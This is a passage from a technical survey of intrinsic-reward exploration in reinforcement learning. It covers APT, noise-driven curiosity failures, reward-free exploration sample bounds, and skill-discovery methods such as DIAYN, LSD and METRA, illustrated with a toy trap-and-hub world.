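4. Add it to the mixture with a small weight, scale down the other weights, and repeat.

The algorithm outputs the whole mixture. At the start of each run, the agent draws one policy from the mixture and follows it to the end. A single run may stay in one part of the environment even if the mixture covers the whole environment evenly. Hazan and colleagues proved that the mixture comes close to the highest possible entropy, given good enough methods for the first and third steps.

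Estimating d(s) is difficult when observations are images. Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, avoid it with a method called active pre-training, or APT, which measures how crowded the neighbourhood of a state is. An encoder turns the observation into a point z with m coordinates. The program then finds the k nearest points to z in a sample of past observations and pays

r = log(1 + (1/k) Σ ‖z − zⱼ‖ᵐ)

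The table works this out for k = 3 and m = 2, using natural logarithms.

| State | Distances to the three nearest points | Average squared distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1, 2, 2 | 3 | log 4 = 1.39 |
| The same state after some visits nearby | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | log 1.5 = 0.41 |
| Familiar | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.03 | log 1.03 = 0.03 |

The reward for the new state is about 47 times the reward for the familiar one. APT's own encoder produces 15 coordinates, which makes the contrast far sharper. The reward is 10.4 if all the neighbours are 2 units away and practically zero if they are all half a unit away.

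APT trains its encoder by contrastive learning, in which the encoder learns to place two slightly altered copies of each image close together and away from other images. Proto-RL, from *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (2021), also uses nearest-neighbour distances. While the agent explores, it learns a representation together with a set of prototypes, reference points around which similar observations cluster.

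### Noise that never becomes familiar

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck in front of anything random. The standard thought experiment is a television showing static, which stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent received a curiosity reward and a reward for reaching a goal. Learning slowed drastically, though some runs eventually reached the goal consistently. ICM's features gave little protection because the agent caused the changes on the screen.

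Randomness in an agent's controls can cause the same problem as the television. In the RND experiments, the Atari games sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state ended up moving back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game, because it could never reliably predict whether one more step would take it through the doorway. When the game's own points were added to both rewards, this agent averaged 400 points and the RND agent averaged 8,152.

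Disagreement is less affected by randomness than prediction error is. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta tested both on images of handwritten digits, where a 0 always led to another 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error kept giving the 1s a higher reward, while disagreement fell almost to zero for both digits. In a maze with a television, an agent rewarded for disagreement also did better than one rewarded for prediction error. Counts and entropy have the same weakness as prediction error if the representation retains the noise, since every screen of static is then a new state.

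Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that noise can also draw an agent away from something worth knowing. In their example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then goes dark. Playing keeps the display on, showing a digit that the agent controls and a colour that changes at random. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so watching it teaches the agent nothing about the machine.

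Viteri and colleagues worked out which choice each reward favours. A reward for surprising observations favours playing, whatever the discount factor, because the random colour gives one bit of surprise each time the display updates. A count bonus also favours playing if it is summed over at least 64 steps. Empowerment favours playing too, because the agent can still change the digit. A reward for information gain, which measures how far the agent's beliefs about the machine shift, favours inspection when future rewards are discounted.

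The analysis covers only policies that maximise each reward perfectly, and it omits RND and ensemble disagreement. A real agent might try both modes during training and record what it learned, even if its final policy never inspects. The example is therefore stronger evidence about which behaviour these rewards favour than about the data an agent would collect.

### Novelty that runs out

Noise keeps a novelty reward high for too long, but the reward can also disappear too soon. RND's reward fades everywhere as the predictor improves, and *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as one of RND's two serious drawbacks. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the fading has no well-defined rate, because it depends on how the predictor's training goes. A count bonus, by contrast, halves whenever the number of visits quadruples.

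In the ICM experiments, an agent trained only on curiosity in the first level of Super Mario Bros. covered an average distance of 319 units when the researchers moved it to the third level without further training. After 1.5 million more training iterations there, still with only a curiosity reward, it covered an average of 98 units. The agent couldn't get past a difficult point and had already learned everything before it, so it received almost no reward. Its policy gradually deteriorated, which Pathak and colleagues compare to boredom.

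In Pratticò and colleagues' experiments, agents visited much of a world during pretraining, but their final policies visited little of it. Fading novelty helps explain this. As a region becomes familiar, visiting it earns less reward and the policy shifts to newer regions, so the final policy reflects what was still new near the end of training. Rewarding state entropy avoids this problem in principle, because visiting states evenly remains the best policy throughout training.

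### What counts as a new state

All these rewards except the exact count depend on a representation to determine which observations are similar. In the curiosity study, Burda and colleagues compared predicting raw pixels with predicting several kinds of features. Pixels worked badly in every environment. Features from a network with fixed random weights worked surprisingly well on Atari, though ICM's learned features did better in 55% of the games. Learned features also transferred better. After training on the first Mario level, agents with either kind had a head start on a similar-looking level, but only those with learned features had one on a level with different colours. However, an encoder that learns features by being trained to recognise the agent's actions may leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

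Multiplying every coordinate in the worked example by 10 changes the rewards, even though the world and the agent's behaviour stay the same. The familiar state now has neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 2, so its reward rises from 0.03 to 1.39. The new state's reward rises to 5.7, which is about 4 times the familiar state's reward, down from 47 times. APT divides its rewards by their running average, but that can't restore the original ratio.

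A contrastive encoder separates images that look different, but how an image looks may have little to do with what the agent can do next. For example, a room with one exit and a room with ten could look almost the same, while a dead end painted in an unusual colour would stand out.

### Covering the trap

Suppose episodes in the trap-and-hub world are so long that the first few steps hardly matter. An agent that always goes right and divides its episodes evenly among the hub and the three rooms has a state entropy of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Giving the trap an equal share of episodes raises this to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so the mixture of policies with the highest entropy enters the trap in one episode out of five. An agent that waits in the hub to keep its options open has a state entropy close to zero.

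A count bonus also draws the agent to the trap. If the agent has visited the hub and each room 100 times but has never visited the trap, it gets a reward of 1 for visiting the trap and about 0.1 for visiting the hub or a room. Because of the reset, entering the trap uses up only the rest of one episode, as entering a room would.

The entropy objective would send the agent into the trap even without a reset. Occupancy is an average over a policy's possible runs, so a policy can score well by choosing at random where to get stuck. Viteri and colleagues analysed a small world in which the first action leads permanently to one of two end states. Every policy that maximises state entropy picks between them at random, which counts as covering both, although the agent reaches only one. In the trap-and-hub world without resets, the agent would likewise have a one-in-five chance of spending its whole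 run in the trap.

Montezuma's Revenge provides an example from a larger environment. Its first level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys and leave easier doors shut. In Burda and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with RND and the game's points rarely did this. Opening a door early earned points immediately, and the novelty reward for saving a key was too small to make up for losing those points. The game's points were part of the cause, but the novelty reward didn't teach the agents to save keys.

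### Why curious agents avoided dying

The curiosity study seems to support the opposite conclusion. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two mazes and a two-player version of Pong. The agents' only reward was the error in predicting the features of the next observation. The researchers recorded game scores but didn't use them in training.

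They also removed the signal that tells a learning algorithm when an episode has ended. Normally, the algorithm counts no reward after a game over, so an agent that receives a positive reward at each step has a reason to stay alive, whatever the reward measures. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, giving an agent a reward of 1 for every step it survives is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, the agent's expected future reward included rewards from the next game.

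Curious agents using ICM's features collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and those using random features did so in 70%. The paper also reports figures of 71% and 67% for most of the training period. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones. A curious agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 of the game's levels. In two-player Pong, where curious agents controlled both sides, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

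Burda and colleagues report that the agents avoided dying, which they attribute to death returning the agents to the beginning of the game. The agents had seen the beginning many times and could predict it well, so it gave them little reward. In Breakout, a new game also restores the original wall of bricks, which is much easier to predict than the irregular pattern left after a long rally.

Suppose an agent earns a novelty reward of 1 per step in unexplored parts of a game and 0.1 in familiar parts. If it needs 50 steps to return to where it died, then with a discount factor γ of 0.99, it loses about 36 units of discounted reward by dying. There would be no loss if the game restarted the agent where it died. If each new game began somewhere the agent had never been, dying could even increase its reward.

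The explanation therefore depends on the games restarting in a familiar place and on it taking time to get back to new material. Surviving also tends to lead to new material, because designers arrange levels and obstacles in a sequence that players see only by staying alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that this design is why curiosity matches the score so well in many games. The explanation also depends on the agents' expected rewards continuing past death, since otherwise the agents wouldn't have taken the dull replay into account.

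The study didn't vary where a game restarted, so it doesn't test the explanation directly. It also doesn't report a count of avoidable deaths. Its evidence consists of game scores, episode lengths and observations of play, and in a game like Breakout the score rises with survival. The earlier Mario agent from the ICM experiments also learned to dodge and kill enemies without any reward for doing so, but this is weaker evidence because death ended that agent's rewards for the episode.

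By contrast, once RND agents had collected all the points they could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, they often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, which keeps their novelty high. These agents were also rewarded for game points during training, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a reward for novelty can favour either avoiding death or playing close to it, depending on where the unfamiliar observations are.

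In the Atari games, an agent that died lost access to new states, so avoiding death resembled keeping options open. In the trap-and-hub world, the same reset follows whether the agent enters the trap or a room. A curious agent therefore has no more reason to avoid the trap than to avoid room A, and if it has visited room A more often, it has a reason to choose the trap.

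## What reward-free exploration can guarantee

A novelty reward will send an agent into the trap as well as the rooms, but it rarely guarantees that the agent has seen enough for a later task. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much exploration an agent needs to prepare for every possible task.

The guarantee applies to a world with S states and A actions, where every episode lasts H steps. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so the total reward in an episode is at most H. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for K episodes without any reward and records what happens. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a policy from the record alone. The policy's expected return from the start of an episode must be within ε of the best possible. With high probability, this must hold for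 all reward functions at once, even one that an opponent picks after studying the record.

### How the algorithm explores

Jin and colleagues' algorithm works in five steps:

1. For each state s and time step h, create a temporary reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. Run EULER, an existing learning algorithm, on this reward for a fixed number of episodes, and keep every policy it tries.
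2. Change these policies so that they choose an action at random when they reach s at step h.
3. Pool the policies for all states and steps. For each further episode, draw one policy at random, follow it and record the result.
4. Estimate the probability of each next state by counting how often each action led there.
5. When a reward arrives, compute a good policy for the estimated dynamics. One way is value iteration, which starts at the last step and works backwards.

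The trap-and-hub world has six states and at most four actions. With episodes of three steps, there are 18 combinations of state and step. The policies for one combination, the trap at step 2, make up 1/18 of the pool. They reach the trap at least half as often as the best policy could, then try each action a quarter of the time. On average, the recorded data therefore includes each action in the trap at step 2 at least once every 144 episodes. The same minimum applies to the hub at step 2.

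For every state that the agent can reach often enough to matter, if the best policy for reaching it and taking a certain action there succeeds with probability λ, the pool does so with probability at least λ/(2SAH).

### States too rare to matter

Some states are so hard to reach that no agent could collect much data about them. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant at step h if at least one policy reaches it at that step with probability δ or more. Room A is not δ-significant at step 2 for any positive δ, because the agent needs two moves to get there. In one of the paper's examples, even the best policy reaches a state only once in a million episodes, so that state is not δ-significant when δ is one in 100,000.

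The algorithm sets δ at ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH insignificant combinations of state and step. Any policy reaches each of them with probability below δ, and a mistake there costs at most H in reward. The total loss is then at most

SH × δ × H = SH² × ε/(2SH²) = ε/2

The agent can therefore choose a nearly optimal policy without knowing anything about these states. A state's significance depends only on how reliably the agent can reach it. The trap and the hub are equally significant because the agent can reach either one with certainty in one move.

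For the remaining states, the estimated dynamics are accurate enough to predict the return of any policy under any reward to within ε. The planner may therefore undervalue the best policy by up to ε and overvalue the policy it chooses by up to ε. If the planner's own calculation is also off by up to ε, the chosen policy falls short of the best by at most 3ε. To keep the total shortfall within ε, it is enough to limit each of these three errors to ε/3.

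### How many episodes it takes

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs at most

H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε episodes

The first term is the number of episodes needed to collect the data, and the second is the number needed to learn to reach every state. Jin and colleagues also proved that any algorithm with this guarantee needs on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes in some worlds. This lower bound grows with the number of states, the number of actions and the accuracy at the same rate as the first term. But the second term is smaller than the first only when ε is below roughly 1/(S²H²), which is 1 in 10,000 for a world with ten states and ten steps.

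Later work removed most of the gap in H. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) dropped the separate search for each state. Its agent keeps an upper bound on how wrong its predictions could be for any policy and any reward, goes where this bound is highest, and stops when the bound at the start state falls below ε/2. This takes about H⁴S²A/ε² episodes. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) reduced H⁴ to H³ by using a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits n as 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n.

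Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, showed that no algorithm can improve on H³ if the dynamics may differ between steps. In their hardest environments, the agent can wait at the start for any length of time, but the results of leaving depend on when it leaves. It must learn about each departure time separately, because a reward specified later may require any one of them. If the dynamics are the same at every step, H² replaces H³.

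Most of these algorithms choose each episode's policy based on the previous episodes, which makes them hard to run in parallel. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) describes a method that lets a polynomial number of agents, exploring together, learn the dynamics in H rounds.

### The price of preparing for every reward

An agent that knows its single reward from the start needs about H³SA/ε² episodes, so preparing for every reward takes S times as many. The table shows only how each requirement grows, because the actual numbers of episodes depend on constants and logarithms that the bounds leave out.

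| Change to the problem | One known reward | Every possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many states | 10 times the episodes | 100 times |
| Twice as many actions | 2 times | 2 times |
| Episodes twice as long | 8 times | 8 times |
| Half the permitted shortfall | 4 times | 4 times |

The extra factor arises because an opponent can exploit errors in the data. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 equally likely states, and the agent tries it 10,000 times. If the reward was fixed beforehand at 1 in half of the states and 0 in the rest, the agent's estimate of the action's average reward will typically be off by about 0.004. An opponent who has seen the data can instead place the reward on the states that came up more often than expected, which makes the estimate off by about 0.04. Reducing this error to 0.004 would take a million tries, 100 times as many.

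Jin and colleagues use the same idea to prove their lower bound. They place many such states at the bottom of a branching tree, and a later reward can make any one of them the state where the agent has to choose well. The agent must therefore learn roughly S probabilities per action at each of roughly S states.

Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the extra factor as additional data collected up front that becomes worthwhile over many tasks. Ignoring constants, reward-free exploration needs less data than training separately for each task once there are more than about S tasks. Separate training is a weak baseline, though, because data from one task also helps with others that have the same dynamics.

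### A limited list of rewards

A designer may not need to prepare for every reward. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a limited list of rewards, fixed before exploration but hidden from the agent until afterwards. If the length of the list is at most polynomial in S, A and H, about H³SA/ε² episodes are enough, the same order as for one known reward. The extra factor of S therefore comes from covering all possible rewards, and hiding the reward during exploration doesn't by itself cause it.

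This result requires a very small ε because the method also needs a lot of data to start up. With ten states, ten actions and ten steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the start-up data is the smaller part of the total only when ε is below about one in a billion. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm raises that threshold to about one in 100.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, removed the start-up requirement for a related problem in which the agent knows all M rewards before it explores. Their algorithm needs about H³SA log M/ε² episodes, and going from a thousand rewards to a million only doubles log M. The algorithm keeps an optimistic and a cautious estimate of how well it can do on each reward, and practises more on the rewards where the two are far apart. They also give a lower bound that grows with log M or S, whichever is smaller. With 100 states,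 this bound reaches the full factor of S only when there are around 10⁴³ rewards.

### When there are too many states to list

These bounds are of no use for a robot with a camera, which may never see the same image twice. One remedy is to describe each state-action pair by d numerical features. In a linear Markov decision process, the reward and the probability of each next state are both weighted sums of these features. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for this case that needs about d³H⁶/ε² episodes, regardless of the number of states.

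During exploration, the agent's reward is proportional to its uncertainty about an action:

uncertainty = β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

Here φ is the list of features, β is a constant, and the matrix Λ summarises the features the agent has already encountered. If every combination of state and action has its own feature, the bonus reduces to β/√(n + 1), which is close to the usual count bonus.

Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, lowered the requirement to about d²H⁵/ε² episodes and proved that some linear problems need on the order of d²H²/ε² even when the agent knows the reward. In the worst case, then, the number of episodes grows with the square of the number of features, whether the agent prepares for every linear reward or learns a single one. This doesn't contradict the factor of S, because a problem with a short list of states is easier than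 the hardest linear problem with the same number of features.

Both results cover only rewards that are weighted sums of the features. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zhou and Gu, 2021) lifted this restriction for linear mixture models, a related class in which only the dynamics have to be linear. Its algorithm needs about d²H⁵/ε² episodes, or H⁴d(H + d)/ε² with a refined bonus, and the paper's lower bound is of order H²d/ε².

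The guarantee fails if the features describe only how valuable actions are and not where they lead. Wang and colleagues constructed worlds in which the best achievable return after each action is a weighted sum of the features, but the dynamics need not be. Each world is a branching tree with two actions at every state. Near the end, exactly one combination of state and action leads to a special state, where one last choice decides whether the agent can earn the main reward. The features don't indicate which combination this is, so the agent has to search blindly. The number of combinations grows from 262,144 with 20 steps to about 275 billion with 40.

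Any reward-free algorithm therefore needs a number of episodes that grows as 2^H. In deterministic worlds like these, an agent that sees rewards while it explores needs only polynomially many episodes, because the returns it observes help it work out the weights. A simulator that lets the agent try any action from any state also avoids the exponential growth. In pretraining, features that can represent the value of every action may therefore still be too poor to guide exploration before the reward is known.

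### What the guarantee means for the trap

In the trap-and-hub world, enough exploration lets the agent plan for a reward in any of the five resting places. The agent needs data about the trap because, if the reward is there, the right policy is to go left and stay. The number of exits does not affect how much of this data it collects. Data from the maximum-entropy mixtures of Hazan and colleagues could support the same guarantee, but Jin and colleagues calculate that the number of episodes would grow with S⁵.

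The guarantee also doesn't determine how a planner chooses between equally good actions. If a task gives the same reward in the trap, the hub and all three rooms, going left is as good as going right, and a planner that always goes left fully meets the requirement. We therefore can't infer from a guarantee about return whether an agent has the option-keeping habit. Some later algorithms, including those of Li and colleagues and of Ridel and Cohen, subtract a penalty for actions with little data. This can steer a policy towards familiar places, but it doesn't favour the hub over the trap when both are equally well explored.

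The framework also removes the usual reasons for caution, because the planner knows the reward before its first move and every exploration episode starts over. Kaufmann and colleagues recall that researchers criticised an early guarantee of this kind for relying on a "restart button". Without restarts, an agent that went left first could never collect data about the rooms.

Chen and Zhang's problem is closer to ordinary multitask reward, since the agent trains on a list of task rewards. But their algorithm also adds a bonus for actions with little data. It produces a separate policy for each reward, so no policy has to act before its task is known.

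## Skill discovery through distinguishable behaviours

Reward-free exploration collects data about the environment, which a planner uses to produce behaviour once a reward is specified, whereas skill discovery trains behaviours directly. The agent practises a set of skills, each with its own code, and earns an intrinsic reward when a separate network can predict the code from the states the agent visits. If each code leads the agent to recognisably different states, a later task may require little more than choosing the right code.

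### Variational intrinsic control

The approach began with *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), which aimed to have an agent discover everything it can reliably do from a given state. Its method, VIC, treats two behaviours as different only if they end in different states. Suppose one behaviour always leads to state 1 and two others always lead to state 2. The last two count as the same option, so to vary its outcomes as much as possible, the agent should use the first behaviour half the time.

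With Z for the code and S for the final state, VIC maximises the mutual information between them, which has two equivalent forms:

I(Z; S) = H(S) − H(S | Z)

I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

In the first form, the agent should reach many different final states overall, but each code should lead to a predictable one. In the second, the agent should use many codes, and the final state should reveal which one it was following. The second form is easier to train on because calculating H(S) requires the probability of each final state averaged over every code, which is hard to obtain. H(Z | S) requires only a guess at the code from the final state, which a neural network called the discriminator can learn to make from examples.

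VIC's policies react to each new state, whereas the original definition of empowerment uses fixed action sequences. Gregor and colleagues showed why this matters with a grid in which a narrow corridor leads to an open square patterned like a chessboard. On cells of one colour only left and right are safe, and on the other only up and down. Any other action sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that commits to a sequence in advance soon loses track of which colour it is on. Empowerment calculated from fixed sequences is therefore low in the square and highest in the safe corridor, where an agent maximising it would stay. Agents trained with VIC learned to move around the square safely. In a noisy grid of four rooms, Gregor and colleagues estimated that fixed sequences of 25 actions could reach about 5 distinguishable states, while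 reactive policies could reach about 46.

VIC was hard to train. It worked with 30 codes in a small grid, but at first failed with neural networks. It also discouraged exploration. When the agent reaches a new state, the discriminator hasn't been trained on it and will probably predict the wrong code, so the agent receives little reward and learns to avoid that state. A second version avoided some of these problems by using the agent's own actions as the code, though *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that this version's reward is biased when the environment is random.

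### The DIAYN recipe

Most later methods follow the simpler recipe of Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, which they call DIAYN:

1. Draw a code z at random, with every code equally likely.
2. Let the policy act for a whole episode with that code as an extra input.
3. Train the discriminator q(z | s) to guess the code from each state along the way.
4. Reward the policy at each step for how much probability the discriminator gave the correct code, then repeat.

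The reward is

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing the code. With five codes, p(z) is 1/5. If the discriminator is certain of the right code, the agent earns log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If it gives the right code a probability of 1/2, the agent earns 1.3 bits, and if it is guessing at random, the agent earns nothing.

The second term is the same for every code, but it affects the agent's incentive to prolong an episode. Without it, the reward would never rise above zero, so an agent able to end the episode would do so as soon as possible. Adding the term gives a positive reward at every step to any skill that the discriminator recognises better than chance.

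DIAYN differs from VIC in three ways. VIC also learns how often to use each code, and it comes to favour the codes that already work, so the others get no practice. On a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, it soon used only a handful of skills, while DIAYN kept training all of them. DIAYN's discriminator also judges every state instead of only the last, which gives the policy more frequent feedback. Finally, DIAYN adds a bonus for acting randomly, so that the full objective is

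H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

A skill that acts randomly has to stay well away from the states other skills visit, or its randomness will carry it into states where the discriminator confuses it with another skill. Skills can still share part of a route. In one test, the agent started in a narrow hallway, and its skills all went down it before spreading out in the room beyond.

Without any task reward, the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards, flip and fall over. A four-legged robot called the ant learned to jump and to walk along curves, but not to walk in a straight line. For each of three robots, Eysenbach and colleagues then took the skill that scored highest on a standard task and trained its policy further. Averaged over five runs, the pretrained policy learned faster than one with random starting weights. This comparison does not count the pretraining steps, and choosing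 the best skill uses the task reward.

They also trained a controller to choose among the finished skills. On one task, the ant had to visit five waypoints in order and was rewarded only when it reached each one. A controller that picked a new skill every 100 steps did better than three algorithms that learned the task without skills. It did better still when the discriminator was given only the position of the ant's centre of mass, which forced the skills to differ in where the ant went.

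### Five skills and a trap

The trap-and-hub world has five resting places, so five codes are enough to give each place its own skill. The table shows the mutual information between the code and the final state for three sets of skills.

| Where the five skills end | Information |
|---|---|
| All at the hub | 0 bits |
| Hub, A, B, C and A again | 1.9 bits |
| Trap, hub, A, B and C | 2.3 bits |

The maximum is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, and the agent can reach it only if one skill enters the trap. In the second row, two skills share room A, so the discriminator can assign each a probability of only 1/2 there, and each earns 1.3 bits. If one of them went to the trap instead, it would earn 2.3 bits once the discriminator learned to recognise it. Being stuck doesn't reduce that skill's reward, because it keeps earning the full amount at every step until the episode ends. The trap would yield no reward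 only if every skill ended there, since the discriminator could then do no better than chance.

The agent may still fail to find this solution. On the skill's first visits to the trap, an untrained discriminator might give each code a probability of 1/5. The skill would then receive zero reward there, compared with 1.3 bits in room A, and might go back to sharing room A. This is the exploration problem that Gregor and colleagues described. Here it keeps the agent out of the trap, but it would also keep the agent out of an unfamiliar room.

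With only four codes, the maximum is 2 bits, and the agent can reach it by leaving out any one of the five places. It scores the same whether it leaves out the trap or the hub. In Ji and colleagues' terms, the method maximises effective empowerment, not potential empowerment.

### When tiny differences are enough

Mutual information depends on whether the discriminator can tell skills apart, not on how much they differ. Suppose a robot has two skills. If it bends one knee to 30 degrees for one skill and 31 degrees for the other, the mutual information is 1 bit, provided the discriminator can measure the angle exactly. Walking ten metres left for one skill and ten metres right for the other also gives 1 bit, but is much harder to learn.

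Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that skills can be distinguishable without being meaningfully diverse, since a slight difference is enough to tell them apart. They included the bonus for random actions partly for this reason, but it isn't always enough. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained a version of DIAYN with continuous codes on the ant, and it learned to hold different postures on the spot. The original DIAYN experiments used a finite set of codes and did produce walking, so the failure depends on the set-up, although the objective itself doesn't favour walking over posing.

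A designer can avoid the problem by giving the discriminator only the robot's position as input. This requires the designer to know in advance that position matters, and skills are no longer rewarded for differing in other ways.

### Rewarding distance

Lipschitz-constrained skill discovery, or LSD, rewards the agent for large differences. A network φ turns each state into a short list of numbers, and the code z is a direction in the same space. A VIC-style discriminator could use φ to guess the code from the change between the first state and the last. If its errors follow a normal distribution, its score is, apart from a constant,

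−½‖z − (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))‖² = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))ᵀz − ½‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖² − ½‖z‖²

The first term on the right is larger when the change in φ is large and points in the direction of the code. The second penalises large changes. LSD keeps only the first term, which splits into a reward for each step:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz

On its own, this would let φ earn unlimited reward by multiplying all its outputs by a million. LSD therefore requires that φ never move two states further apart than they really are:

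‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

Under the Lipschitz constraint, in one dimension with the codes +1 and −1 and φ equal to position in metres, a skill that moves ten metres in its own direction earns a reward of 10, and one that moves a millimetre earns 0.001.

A finite set of codes also needs a different encoding. The usual one puts a 1 in the code's own place and 0 everywhere else, so the codes have a positive average. All the skills could then go to the same distant state and still receive a positive reward on average. LSD replaces the zeros with small negative numbers so that the average code is zero, and skills that all went to the same state would get no reward on average.

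The researchers ran each experiment eight times and measured coverage by counting the one-by-one squares of floor that 200 random trajectories entered. On both the ant and a humanoid, LSD covered more squares than every earlier method they tested, including those given hand-picked position information. With 16 separate codes, the ant learned five ways of moving across the floor, six rotations, three poses and two flips.

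The agent can also use the learned φ to reach a goal g without further training, by repeatedly choosing the code that points from φ(s) to φ(g). But LSD measures distance using the numbers that describe the state, and the LSD paper acknowledges that this may not work for camera images. A shadow can change thousands of pixels, while a robot moving across the room may change only a few.

### METRA and distance in time

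*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) measures the distance between two states by the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other, which doesn't depend on whether the agent observes joint angles or images. It also replaces mutual information with a related measure based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. This measure grows as the skills' end states get further apart, whereas mutual information stops growing once the discriminator can tell the skills apart.

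In practice, METRA uses the same reward as LSD with a different constraint:

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 whenever one step leads from s to s′

φ can change by at most 1 per step, so if getting from u to v takes k steps, φ(u) and φ(v) are at most k apart. Training alternates between adjusting φ so that its changes match the codes and updating the policy using the resulting reward.

Because the code has only a few dimensions, φ has to leave out most of the state. The objective favours whatever takes longest to traverse. A robot can change its leg position in a few steps but needs many more to cross a floor, so a two-dimensional φ should come to represent location. This happened with both the ant and a humanoid that observed only images.

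METRA also gives the agent a stronger reason to learn the trap. Suppose there are two codes, +1 and −1, and φ maps each place to a single number. The best assignment is −1 for the trap, 0 for the start, 1 for the hub and 2 for each room. A skill that goes to the trap then earns 1 and one that goes to a room earns 2, for an average of 1.5. Two skills that went to different rooms would average only 1, because the rooms are two steps apart through the hub and φ can't place them any further apart than that. A mutual-information objective would give either pair 1 bit.

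This result would be the same if the agent could leave the trap. METRA treats distance as the same in both directions, which Park and colleagues say may be too restrictive in environments with many one-way moves. They suggest an asymmetric measure as future work.

### How well METRA worked

The experiments covered five simulated environments:

| Environment | What the agent observes | METRA's codes |
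|---|---|---|
| Ant | 29 numbers | Two-dimensional, continuous |
| HalfCheetah | 18 numbers | 16 separate codes |
| Quadruped | Images of 64 by 64 pixels | Four-dimensional, continuous |
| Humanoid | Images of 64 by 64 pixels | Two-dimensional, continuous |
| Kitchen, with a robot arm | Images of 64 by 64 pixels | 24 separate codes |

The team compared METRA with 11 earlier methods, mostly over eight runs each. To measure coverage after training, they ran 48 randomly chosen skills and counted the squares of floor the robot entered. In the kitchen, they instead counted how many of six set tasks it happened to complete. METRA had the best coverage in most environments, and it was the only method that learned to move the quadruped or the humanoid around using images as input.

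For pure exploration methods, including RND and ICM, the coverage count in the four locomotion environments included everything the agent visited during training. This favours them, since their final policies may visit much less. METRA still covered more in most of the environments. The exploration methods struggled with the ant and the humanoid, where an agent can keep finding new combinations of joint angles and speeds almost endlessly without travelling far.

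The skills also helped with later tasks. In tests with four runs per method, a controller that chose a new skill every 25 or 50 steps achieved the best or nearly the best results on five tasks, such as jumping hurdles or reaching a random point. On five further tasks, the agent had to reach a given goal state, and METRA chose a code that pointed towards the goal. It did better on all five than LEXA, which explores with Plan2Explore while training a separate goal-reaching policy.

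These tests suit METRA in some respects. In four of the five environments, coverage is measured by the robot's location, and most of the later tasks require the robot to reach a location. A low-dimensional φ tends to represent location. For the image-based robots, a colour gradient on the floor also indicated the agent's position. The results are therefore good evidence that METRA teaches robots to travel, but weaker evidence that it finds whatever skills an unknown task might need.

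### Is this still mutual information?

In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) disputed the apparent lesson of METRA's success, that maximising mutual information was the wrong approach. (MISL stands for "mutual information skill learning".) They pointed out that METRA's program uses one penalty for all steps together, so it limits only the average squared change in φ and doesn't enforce the constraint on every step. After 20 million steps with the ant, that average was 0.988, close to the limit of 1, but the individual values were widely spread.

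With the constraint in this form, METRA's method for training φ closely approximates a standard lower bound on the mutual information between the code and a step from s to s′:

average of (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz − average of log [average over random codes z′ of exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz′)]

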